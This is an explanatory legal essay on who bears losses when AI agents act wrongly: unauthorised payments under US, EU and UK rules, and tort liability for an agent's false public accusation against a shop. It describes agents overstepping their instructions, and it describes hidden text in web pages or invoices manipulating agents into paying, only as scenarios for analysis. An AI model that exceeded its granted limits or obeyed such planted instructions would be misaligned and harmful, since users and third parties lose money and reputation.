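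American courts can take a broad view of what counts as a benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his credit card account. He could not call later charges unauthorised, even if somebody other than that user had made them. An issuer might argue that the convenience of having an agent is also a benefit, though a less obvious one than cash.

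### The European rules

The EU's current rules are in the second Payment Services Directive of 2015. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form that she and her bank agreed. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud. If she denies authorising a payment, a record that someone used her card does not necessarily prove that she authorised it. She must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

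The user bears at most €50 of the loss, and only if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card. She pays nothing if she could not have detected the card's loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to protect her card and passwords. Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card where anyone could find it. Under Regulation E, an American bank cannot increase a debit card holder's share of the loss for carelessness.

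The directive also requires strong authentication: the payer must confirm an online payment with at least two of something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). She must see the amount and the payee, and her approval is valid only for those. Ana's phone should therefore have shown her "€1,400" and the name of the shop before any money moved. Banks may skip the check for payments up to €30, low-risk payments up to €500, and payments to sellers the customer has listed as trusted. None of these exceptions covers a €1,400 purchase from a new shop.

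If the payment went through anyway, either the bank did not require strong authentication or the agent could complete it with Ana's credentials. If the bank did not require it, she pays nothing for an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. If the agent used her credentials, the bank can argue that she was grossly negligent. That argument would be strong if she had let the software read every security code sent to her phone, but weak if she had connected it through a service the bank offered for agents.

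European law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for a person to whom the consumer gave access. To treat the agent's approval as Ana's, a bank has to show that her consent covered the payment, so her €100 limit matters more than it would under American law. The bank's best argument is that it received consent in the agreed form and did not know about the limit.

Another European rule may help a payer who gave a standing permission. If a payment goes through the seller, as a card payment does, a payer who authorised it without approving an exact amount can claim a refund within eight weeks. The amount must be more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending. Fourteen times her usual maximum might well qualify. However, if the agent's order for exactly €1,400 counts as her own authorisation, she approved an exact amount and cannot use the rule.

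### When the fraudster deceives the software

British law has kept the European consent rule but caps the user's share of the loss at £35 instead of €50. Since October 2024 it has also required banks to reimburse many fraud victims who made a bank transfer themselves. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, by Arzu Abbasova, describes a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that makes the agent use new bank details. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent this task. But the reimbursement scheme covers payments obtained by fraudsters who "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived only the software.

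Abbasova distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from permission to choose whom to pay. The distinction is sensible because the bank can check the account number against a list. Under the first permission, a payment to a new account would be outside the owner's consent, even if the invoice looked convincing to the agent.

The EU's next Payment Services Regulation may leave the same gap. According to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), the agreed text will require banks to reimburse victims of impersonation fraud and of other scams that better fraud prevention by the bank would have addressed. Banks will also have to check that the payee's name matches the account. These rules would not have helped with the coffee machine, because it came from a real shop.

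Negotiators reached a deal on the regulation in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*). A European Parliament committee approved it on 5 May. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected publication in the second half of 2026 and compliance in the first half of 2028. Ecovis estimates about 21 months between publication and compliance, so publication after September 2026 would push compliance into the second half of 2028. The 2015 directive continues to apply until the compliance date.

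### Ana's loss in three variants

The table shows what Ana's bank or card issuer could leave her to pay in three versions of the story. In the first, the agent misread her instruction. In the second, hidden text on a malicious web page made it buy the machine. In the third, she had raised her limit to €1,500 for a birthday present and forgotten to lower it. The figures assume that she reports the payment promptly, leaves the machine in its box and gets no refund from the shop. The American rows use the same numbers in dollars.

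| Rules | The agent misread her | A web page misled it | She had raised the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | $1,400 | $1,400, or at most $50 if the criminal counts as the payer | $1,400 |
| US credit card | $1,400, or at most $50 if the agent had no apparent authority | At most $50 if the purchase counts as fraud, otherwise $1,400 | $1,400 |
| EU, without strong authentication | €0 if her consent did not cover the payment, otherwise €1,400 | €0 if her consent did not cover the payment, otherwise €1,400 | €1,400 |
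| EU, agent used her credentials to authenticate | At most €50, or €1,400 if her consent covered it or she was grossly negligent | At most €50, or €1,400 if her consent covered it or she was grossly negligent | €1,400 |

In the third variant, she bears the full loss everywhere because forgetting a permission does not withdraw it. In Europe she could argue that the amount was unexpected, but the bank would point to the limit she had set herself. A limit increase that expired after a day would have prevented the loss.

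Most of the other cells contain two very different figures, which makes small disputes hard to settle. If Ana has an even chance of persuading a court that the criminal made the debit card payment, her expected loss is $725, and a lawyer could easily cost more than she hopes to save. In Europe, using her right to return the machine, at a cost of about €25, will usually be better than arguing with the bank.

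### Banks write their own answers

American regulators have not settled who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment the user did not want. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that neither federal regulators nor most state regulators had issued specific guidance on agents in consumer payments, and Chargeflow still found none from the CFPB in November. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that officials privately welcomed the restrictions large banks placed on outside agents in October. The officials also thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise such software and who is liable when it fails.

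Bank of America said that its restrictions would last while it worked out who is ultimately liable for agents' payments. Other banks have answered that question in their terms. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that, from 24 November, it may treat requests through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". Citibank's new terms go further and treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, even after a hack, as Song (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* ("At Citibank, customers are liable even if an AI agent is hacked").

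Such terms may not be fully enforceable, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements from waiving the rights it gives consumers. A bank can remind customers that they are liable for transfers by people they give access to, since Regulation E already says so. But it cannot make a customer liable for a thief's transfer by labeling it the customer's own, so Citibank's clause on hacked agents is the most open to challenge. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

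The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has been more active. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*). In November it published guidance for companies that offer agents, which Albu (2026) summarised in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The regulator's main concern is software that moves money, arranges borrowing or invests at speed. Companies must work out which of these activities need its authorisation, but the answer does not determine whether a customer authorised a particular payment.

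### What the card networks can change

Visa and Mastercard launched programmes for agents in 2025. These programmes replace the card number with a token for a particular agent and let the cardholder set limits on the token's use. The card issuer can then recognise the agent's payments and decline any that break the limits. Without such a system, an issuer may see what an agent spent but not what the cardholder authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that bankers discussed this problem at a November conference.

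Limits and signed mandates also affect the chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment. Ana complains to her issuer, which sends the claim through the network to the shop's bank. The shop can accept the loss or submit evidence, such as proof that the order came from Ana's account and that a courier delivered it to her address. This evidence helps against a customer who falsely claims that a stranger used her card, but it proves little in a dispute about an agent, because everyone agrees that Ana's own software placed the order.

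A mandate is better evidence of what Ana allowed. If the shop received a €100 limit and charged €1,400, the network has a good reason to make the shop bear the loss. If the mandate allowed €1,500, she has little basis for disputing the charge. It is harder to allocate the loss when the payment is within the limit but a malicious page manipulated the agent into choosing the product, because a valid signature does not show why the agent bought it.

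These rules are contracts between banks, shops and networks. They can move a loss from an issuer to a shop or give cardholders more protection than the law does, but they cannot take away the protection the law guarantees. The major American networks already promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, not even the $50 the law allows, but that promise does not settle whether an agent's purchase was unauthorised.

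The value of a mandate therefore depends on which law applies. In Europe, a signed €100 limit is evidence that Ana did not consent to pay €1,400. For an American credit card, it may show that a shop that received it could not reasonably have believed the agent had authority. For an American debit card, it may only prove that she gave access to someone who then exceeded her limit, in which case Regulation E leaves her with the whole loss.

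An agent can also make a payment that these protections don't cover. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower fees may pay through new systems, including those using stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Such systems may offer no chargebacks, and consumer payment law may not cover them. Ana could then lose €1,400 even in a clear case of theft, so her grant should specify how the agent may pay.

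### The case for a separate liability rule

Banks argue that the existing rules could make them cover losses caused by software they neither built nor chose. An issuer often cannot tell whether an agent is faulty or controlled by a criminal. Federal examiners regularly inspect banks but not most AI developers. The Consumer Bankers Association also fears that one common error, such as ordering 500 apples instead of five, could produce more disputes than current systems can handle. It concludes that whoever can best manage a risk must do so, and suggests private network rules that would bind developers and shops as well as banks. A "distinct minority" of those at its 2025 symposium wanted legislation.

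The bankers are right about who can repair the software, but they also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, and an agent could easily move a customer's savings to a bank that pays more. A bank that blocks every agent until someone settles the liability question also protects those deposits.

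The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the symposium, but its rules barred attributing comments to them. The Center has long urged Congress to protect people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, and to make banks share the cost. The same reasoning applies to unwanted payments made by agents. The white paper records doubts that consumers could pursue small claims against providers, because of legal costs and arbitration clauses. A bank can refund its customers and pursue the provider for many losses at once. If one user in a thousand suffered an unwanted €1,400 payment each year, refunding them all would cost €1.40 per user per year, spread across all users.

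That figure would rise if refunds made users careless or encouraged false claims. Anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the agent, and a bank that never saw the instructions would struggle to prove otherwise. This is a good reason not to refund every unwanted payment, but it does not justify making the user bear every loss.

A better rule would require banks to let customers register a payment limit for each agent. Any payment above a limit registered before the purchase would be unauthorised, even though the customer had given the agent access, and she would bear at most $50 of the loss. Ana would then pay at most $50 in the first two variants and the full $1,400 in the third. She could not invent the limit afterwards, and the bank could avoid almost all of the refunds by declining payments above the limit.

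A criminal could still make the agent buy a worthless item for €90, which is within Ana's limit. The bank cannot easily detect this, but the provider can train and test its agent to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. The bank should therefore refund Ana as it would after a theft, and should be able to recover the money from the provider if the agent failed a test it should have passed.

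## Deciding who pays when the agent harms someone else

The shop that Ana's agent accused lost €3,000 in sales over a post. It has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, because payment law does not cover this loss and the shop has no contract about the post with Ana, the company that runs her agent, or the company that built the model.

Suppose the post accused the shop of selling used coffee machines as new. The shop has to find someone to sue, show why that person is responsible, and prove how much the post cost it. The last step will probably reduce the claim, because courts compensate lost profit, not lost turnover. If the unsold machines cost the shop €2,100 and are still in the storeroom, its loss is closer to €900.

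### The user

Ana will usually owe the shop money only if she was at fault, most commonly through negligence. The shop must prove that she owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that she failed to do so, and that this caused its loss. She could have been careless in choosing the agent, instructing it or supervising it, for example by picking one known for publishing attacks, telling it to get her money back by any means, or ignoring a notification about the draft.

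Her main defence is that she could not have foreseen a public accusation from a shopping agent. A written grant that excludes public posts also helps, because it shows she gave careful instructions. But if she left the agent logged in to a review site, the shop can reply that she relied on an instruction when she could have removed the access. Her defence will also weaken as people learn how often agents overstep.

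Liu and Ma (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* ("Sources of the duty of care of generative AI users"), propose that ordinary users should normally label AI content and check the results. Professionals whose use carries high risks should also manage those risks, control the quality of their input data, and maintain the system. The duty to check results suits a chatbot, whose user can read an answer before passing it on. When an agent publishes something itself, the user can check it only after it is public, so she has to take care beforehand.

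### The deployer and the employee analogy

If an employee defames a competitor in the course of her work, the common law doctrine of vicarious liability makes her employer pay, however carefully the employer chose and supervised her. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls it, and can spread the cost of accidents over the whole business. These reasons also apply to a company that uses an AI agent to deal with its customers.

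Kolt cites several scholars who have explored the analogy between AI systems and employees. Anat Lior argued in 2020 that whoever uses an AI system should be liable for it as an employer is for an employee. Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2023 that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls and benefits from it.

Strictly, vicarious liability holds an employer liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and software cannot commit one because it has no duties to breach. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would solve this by comparing the software's behaviour with what the law expects of a reasonable person doing the same task. Otherwise, a company could lower its standard of care by replacing its staff with software. This argument is strong when a business uses the software, because its customers and competitors would lose protection because of a decision they had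 no part in.

An employer does not have to pay for harm caused by a driver who takes the company van on a private trip. Software doesn't act for private purposes, so courts would need another limit on liability. They could ask whether the harm was a typical risk of the task. Pressuring a shop is closely connected with seeking a refund, but mining cryptocurrency would be well outside a shopping agent's job.

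Section 831 of the German Civil Code offers a middle way. A person who uses a helper must pay for harm the helper unlawfully causes while doing the job, unless she proves that she took care in choosing and supervising the helper or that the harm would have happened even with such care. The rule was written for human helpers, and lawyers disagree about extending it to software. It would suit AI agents well because it puts the burden of proof on the deployer, who has logs that the injured party lacks.

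The analogy is less convincing for Ana. She chose the errand, but the company that runs the agent decides how it works and can change it overnight. Common-law courts distinguish employees from independent contractors largely by who controls how the work is done, and a customer does not usually pay for a contractor's wrongs. By that test, Ana resembles a courier firm's customer, and the company resembles the courier's employer.

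### When the vendor is the legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a software company that may itself be an agent in the legal sense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

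American anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She distinguished Workday's software from spreadsheets and email programs, to which employers delegate no hiring decisions. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

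Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations would support a claim if they were true. *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of rules for AI agents, therefore overstates the ruling a little when it says the ruling established that vendors can face liability like an employer's. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the relevant period. Lin did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

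The legal agent in this theory is the company, so the usual objection that software has no money or duties does not apply. The employers also remain liable, which gives applicants more than one solvent defendant. The shop could not use the ruling directly, because the ruling depends on employment statutes. But ordinary agency law has long held agents liable for wrongs they commit for a principal. If a court treated the company running Ana's agent as her legal agent, acting for her would not excuse the company from liability for its own wrongs.

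### Careless design by the provider

A provider can be negligent in designing or testing an agent, or in failing to warn about it. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* mentions that in March 2026 a Californian jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. American juries can therefore find a company negligent for how it designed its software.

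Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. In a version for a single precaution, leaving it out is careless if

*B* < *p* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *p* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of that loss. Suppose that each year one agent in 2,000 publishes a false accusation that costs somebody €3,000, an average of €1.50 per user. A screen that asked before every public post and prevented 80% of these accusations would save €1.20. If the average user posts four times a year and spends ten seconds on each request, the screen costs about €0.22 of her time at €20 an hour, so leaving it out is careless.

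However, if users caught only 13.6% of the bad posts, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the screen would prevent about €0.20 of harm and cost slightly more than it saved. Leaving out the ability to post would prevent all the harm, and few users of a shopping agent would miss it. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but a provider could collect them.

In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim of careless design against OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and Walters had lost nothing. An agent's provider could rely on much less of this defense. In Ana's case, the shop's customers read the accusation under her name, with no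 warning about AI, and stopped buying.

The shop would still have to show what a careful provider would have done differently, which is hard for an outsider. *Governance & Regulation* cites a survey of 30 leading agents in which most developers had published little about safety or testing.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves they were careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers argued over whether software was a product.

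The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the buyer's phone or on a remote server, and its introductory recitals mention AI systems. An AI agent is therefore a product. The model inside it may count as a component, and if that component is defective, the company that built it can be liable alongside the agent's manufacturer. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

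A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to learn after release. A manufacturer whose agent changes with experience cannot avoid liability simply by saying that the dangerous behaviour appeared later.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. This defence does not cover a defect caused by software, an update or a missing safety update while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably keeps control for as long as the service lasts.

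An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

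Suppose somebody buys a new agent next year to tidy her online storage, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of private data, so she can claim the €800 that a specialist charges to recover them. She would have no loss to claim for if she could restore them from a free backup. She asks the provider for the agent's log. If the provider ignores a court's order to produce it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the log shows that she told the agent to delete everything and confirmed it twice, the provider has a good defence.

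The main defence left to providers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Member states may restrict this defence. It would be hard to use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, because researchers have already published tests that detect this behaviour. A provider also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in the agent, although it can try to recover the money from the hacker. The victim is therefore better protected than Ana is under payment law when a malicious web page deceives her agent.

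### Harm outside the directive

The shop cannot recover its lost sales under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and so excludes companies. Even a shopkeeper trading under her own name could not claim, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a fall in sales. The same limit excludes privacy violations and discrimination. Most of the harm a shopping or office agent can cause is financial, so the directive matters much less for such agents than the attention to "software as a product" suggests. It matters more for an agent that controls a heater or gives instructions about medicine.

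The directive would not apply to Ana's agent anyway, because she was already using it in October. Under the directive's recitals, substantially modified software counts as newly placed on the market, so a major new version released after 9 December could bring the agent within the rules, though minor updates would not.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the shop a little. It would have kept the requirement of fault but allowed courts to presume that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused the AI system's output. Claimants would have received the most help with high-risk systems. For an ordinary shopping agent, a court could have presumed the causal link only if the shop would have found it excessively difficult to prove, and the shop would still have had to prove that someone was careless. The Commission announced in February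 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### "The AI did it" in California

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers Ana as well as both companies.

The law does not make any of them automatically liable. The shop must still prove every element of its claim, and defendants may present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. A defence lawyer can therefore argue that "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" instead of "the agent acted on its own". The two arguments are so similar that juries may struggle to distinguish them.

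The California bill may still help plaintiffs when a defendant would otherwise argue that the software's independent choice broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Courts were already sceptical of such arguments, and Air Canada failed when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The bill therefore mainly spares plaintiffs from having to argue the point.

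### The Chinese court's opinion

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on how courts should decide AI disputes. Zhao explains that it is a policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law but has considerable practical authority over how courts apply existing law. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry also explained existing rules in a guide to civil liability for AI use, published in April.

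Article 3 makes fault the default. A court may hold someone liable without fault, or presume fault, only where another law provides for it. To judge fault, the court weighs:

- the setting in which someone used the AI system, its degree of autonomy, its transparency, and its possible risks and reach
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

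Shen Weixing, who heads a law and AI institute at Tsinghua University, defended the choice in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) ("AI disputes now have a yardstick"). He argued that companies that are not at fault do not have to pay, so the fear of being blamed for every mishap will not discourage innovation. His argument is about the industry as a whole and does not explain why an accused shop should bear the burden of encouraging innovation.

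Article 7 covers generative AI that automatically produces content damaging someone's reputation or privacy. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act promptly, for example by stopping the content. Si Yanli, a court official quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026), justified this by saying providers can hardly review every result or foresee what users will type. The drafters borrowed the rule from the law on internet platforms.

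The rule suits a chatbot that repeats the same falsehood whenever someone asks, but is less suitable for an agent, which may do all its damage before the victim knows whom to notify. Suppose the accusation costs the shop €500 a day for six days, and the shop sends a valid notice at the end of the second day. If the provider acts at once, it probably owes nothing under this rule, though the shop has lost €1,000. If the provider does nothing, the rule applies most clearly to the remaining €2,000.

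A provider may sometimes have to act before it receives a notice. The Civil Code makes internet services jointly liable if they do nothing when they know or should know that a user is violating someone's rights. According to *People's Court Daily*, the court's own newspaper, the judges who approved the opinion would not rule out applying this to AI providers that ignore obvious violations, and thought that companies that take the profits must also take responsibility.

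The opinion also has an article on product liability, which defines AI products and covers how to identify a defect. Product liability is one of the exceptions to Article 3, because Chinese law already holds producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. *Product Liability and Safety*, by Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), describes a Jiangsu court's ruling on a car's automatic braking. The system could not detect certain objects, but the manual clearly said so, and the court found no defect. That reasoning works poorly for agents that deal with outsiders, because outsiders don't see the manual. The shop, for example, would never see a warning to Ana that her agent may publish false statements.

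*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the legislation on AI product liability"), a 2024 article, argues that even the information an AI system produces could be a product. The European directive's recitals, by contrast, exclude information. The article also argues that courts should distinguish AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one, because a person's own decision may break the causal link only when the AI is assisting.

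### Whether more autonomy means more responsibility

The opinion says that courts should divide responsibility reasonably among developers, providers and users, taking account of how much control different kinds of model allow. Judge Li Jian, describing the rules for copyright in *China Youth Daily*, said that nobody can escape liability by pointing out that AI generated the content, and that responsibility should match a party's ability to control the outcome and its duty of care. It would be a stretch to quote him as stating a general rule for agents.

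Article 3 lists autonomy as a factor without specifying whose fault it increases, so it does not establish that providers owe more care when their agents are more autonomous. The court newspaper's account of the drafting calls for providers to take on more responsibility, citing their profits and the safety of users, but does not connect this responsibility with autonomy.

The factors could point that way in an individual case. Ana is less able to foresee and control a highly autonomous agent, so she is less likely to be at fault. Her provider becomes more likely to be at fault only if it had a practical way to prevent the harm. If it had none, more autonomy reduces Ana's responsibility without increasing anyone else's, and the shop bears the loss.

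Free software widens this gap. According to another *People's Court Daily* report, courts may excuse people who publish open-source code modules free of charge and disclose their functions and security risks. This provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, but it resembles the European exclusion. Such rules protect volunteers who cannot control what strangers do with their code. But they may leave someone harmed by a free agent with only its user to sue, and in the matplotlib case the person running the agent came forward only anonymously.

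### What the terms of service can shift

Providers often use their terms of service to limit what they owe users and to shift the cost of third-party claims onto them. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also required businesses to compensate OpenAI for third-party claims arising from their use of the service.

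The shop never agreed to these terms, so they don't stop it from suing the provider, but they do affect who bears the loss afterwards. If Ana had to pay the shop €3,000 and an equivalent cap of €100 applied to her, she could recover at most €100 from the provider, even if the provider's poor design had caused the post.

Courts enforce such terms more readily between businesses than against consumers. EU law invalidates unfair standard terms in consumer contracts, and the new directive prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability to people injured by defective products. German law does not let a company use standard terms to exclude liability to a consumer for gross negligence. Chinese law voids any clause that excuses property damage caused on purpose or by gross negligence.

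California generally allows companies to limit their liability for ordinary carelessness, with exceptions for services that affect the public interest. But its Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for harm that a party causes wilfully. A provider that knows its agent publishes false accusations and leaves it running might come close to causing harm wilfully. If an American user has an ordinary complaint about poor design, courts will often enforce the limit, and an arbitration clause may prevent her from suing in court at all.

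### The accusation under three laws

In Germany, the shop can rely on section 824 of the Civil Code instead of general negligence. Section 824 makes a person liable for spreading a false statement of fact that harms someone's business, if they should have known it was false. Ana did not know the post existed, so the shop must show that she was responsible for the agent's post and careless about its truth. The shop can more easily demand that she remove the post, because an order to remove a false statement does not depend on fault.

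A 2013 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice would help the companies. Google's search box had suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content, but held that Google generally had to act only once it knew of the violation. But a court could treat the agent's published accusation differently from a search suggestion, because the agent composed a complete statement and chose where to publish it.

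In California, the shop could sue for defamation. It would have to prove that the statement was false, that others read it, and that the defendant was at least negligent. Strict product liability is unlikely to help, because American courts generally reserve it for injury and damaged property.

Chinese law protects the reputation of companies as well as people, and courts would assess fault using the factors in Article 3. The table covers the case where the shop can prove its loss.

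| Possible payer | Germany | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pays if she carelessly allowed the post | Pays if she was negligent, and cannot plead that the agent acted alone | Pays if she could foresee and control the harm but took too little care |
| The deployer | Pays if it ignored a notice, or under section 831 if that covers software and it cannot prove care | Pays if it ran the agent negligently, and perhaps by analogy with an employer | Pays if it ignored a notice or an obvious violation |
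| The company that built the model | Probably does not pay, because it had no control over the post | Pays only if the shop proves a careless design | Pays only if it was at fault, which is hard to show without control |

The deployer is the most promising defendant in all three places. It could have blocked public posts, it has the records, and it probably has more money than Ana. But the shop may recover nothing under any of the three laws if it cannot prove carelessness and nobody ignored a notice. A lawsuit over a profit of perhaps €900 may also cost more than it brings in.

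### Strict liability for deployers

The most direct way to close this gap is to make deployers pay without proof of fault. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the responsible parties and allocating liability for AI applications"), a 2024 Chinese article, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, a presumption of fault for limited-risk AI, and ordinary fault liability for low-risk AI.

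One advantage of strict liability over negligence is that deployers who must pay for every accident will stop using agents where the harm exceeds the benefit. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays nothing, so it has no reason to ask whether it should use an agent for the task at all.

The proposal is less persuasive for false statements. A person who posts an untrue review in good faith is generally liable only if she was careless, so the shop would have more protection against untrue reviews posted by software than against those posted by people. American constitutional law is also an obstacle, because in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the US Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least when the statement concerns a public matter.

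A better compromise for financial harm would be to presume that businesses running agents are at fault, as the German rule on helpers does. The deployer would win if it could prove from its logs that it had set sensible limits, tested the agent adequately and responded quickly. The shop would no longer lose merely because it could not see those logs. Strict liability could apply to agents that control dangerous equipment. The case for presuming fault against a household is weak, because Ana has neither the logs nor the expertise to rebut the presumption.

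### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worthless if the defendant has no money. Compulsory insurance would solve this and spread the cost. If one agent in 2,000 causes a €3,000 loss each year, as assumed earlier, insurance for a million users would pay about 500 claims a year, or €1.5 million, and cost each user €1.50 a year before administration. An insurer could charge less for agents that cannot post in public, which would give providers a reason to remove public posting.

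Agents are harder to insure than those figures suggest, because many users run the same model. If a faulty update made 1% of those million agents each publish an accusation that led to a €3,000 claim in the same week, the claims would total €30 million, or 20 years of ordinary losses. Insurers manage such risks with reinsurance and caps on payouts, but they need data to set a price. Some are limiting their coverage of AI instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies.

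Compulsory insurance would also miss the worst cases, because someone who runs an agent anonymously is unlikely to buy a policy. A scheme would therefore need a fund for victims of uninsured agents, or a rule that websites accept only agents with proof of insurance. In Ana's case, it would be simpler to require the deployer to insure all its users together.

### Making the agent follow the law

Courts award damages only after the harm, so some scholars want to put legal duties on the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when the user orders them to. The law would treat agents as having duties without giving them rights or property. The paper's main concern is an agent that obeys its user perfectly, even when ordered to commit a crime. A human employee may refuse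 or report such an order, and replacing her with obedient software would remove that check.

A court cannot punish a program, so someone has to test the agent before release and stop or change it if it fails. In practice, this duty falls on the provider and deployer. The duty is useful because it gives courts a standard for the agent's behaviour, which the employee analogy does not provide.

Defamation law is difficult for an agent to follow because whether the accusation is lawful depends on whether the shop really sold used machines, which the agent may be unable to find out. An agent that refused to publish anything potentially defamatory would also refuse to help a customer expose a genuine fraud. A procedural rule would work better, such as refusing to publish an accusation unless the user has supplied evidence and approved the exact words. Under that rule, the agent could still help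 honest customers, and Ana's agent would have been stopped.

### Legal personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could in the long run become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a status. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

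Supporters of legal personality for AI agents point out that companies are legal persons without minds or bodies. Personality would give victims a single defendant, so they would not have to search for a careless human. But a company can pay because its owners put money into it. If the law required each agent to hold €1,000, the shop could recover at most a third of its €3,000 from the agent, and the deployer would argue that it owed nothing more. If the law required each agent to hold enough to cover any likely claim, the scheme would work much like compulsory insurance but add an unnecessary legal person.

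Several US states have excluded AI from legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, which suggests that legislators were thinking about rights at least as much as unpaid damages.

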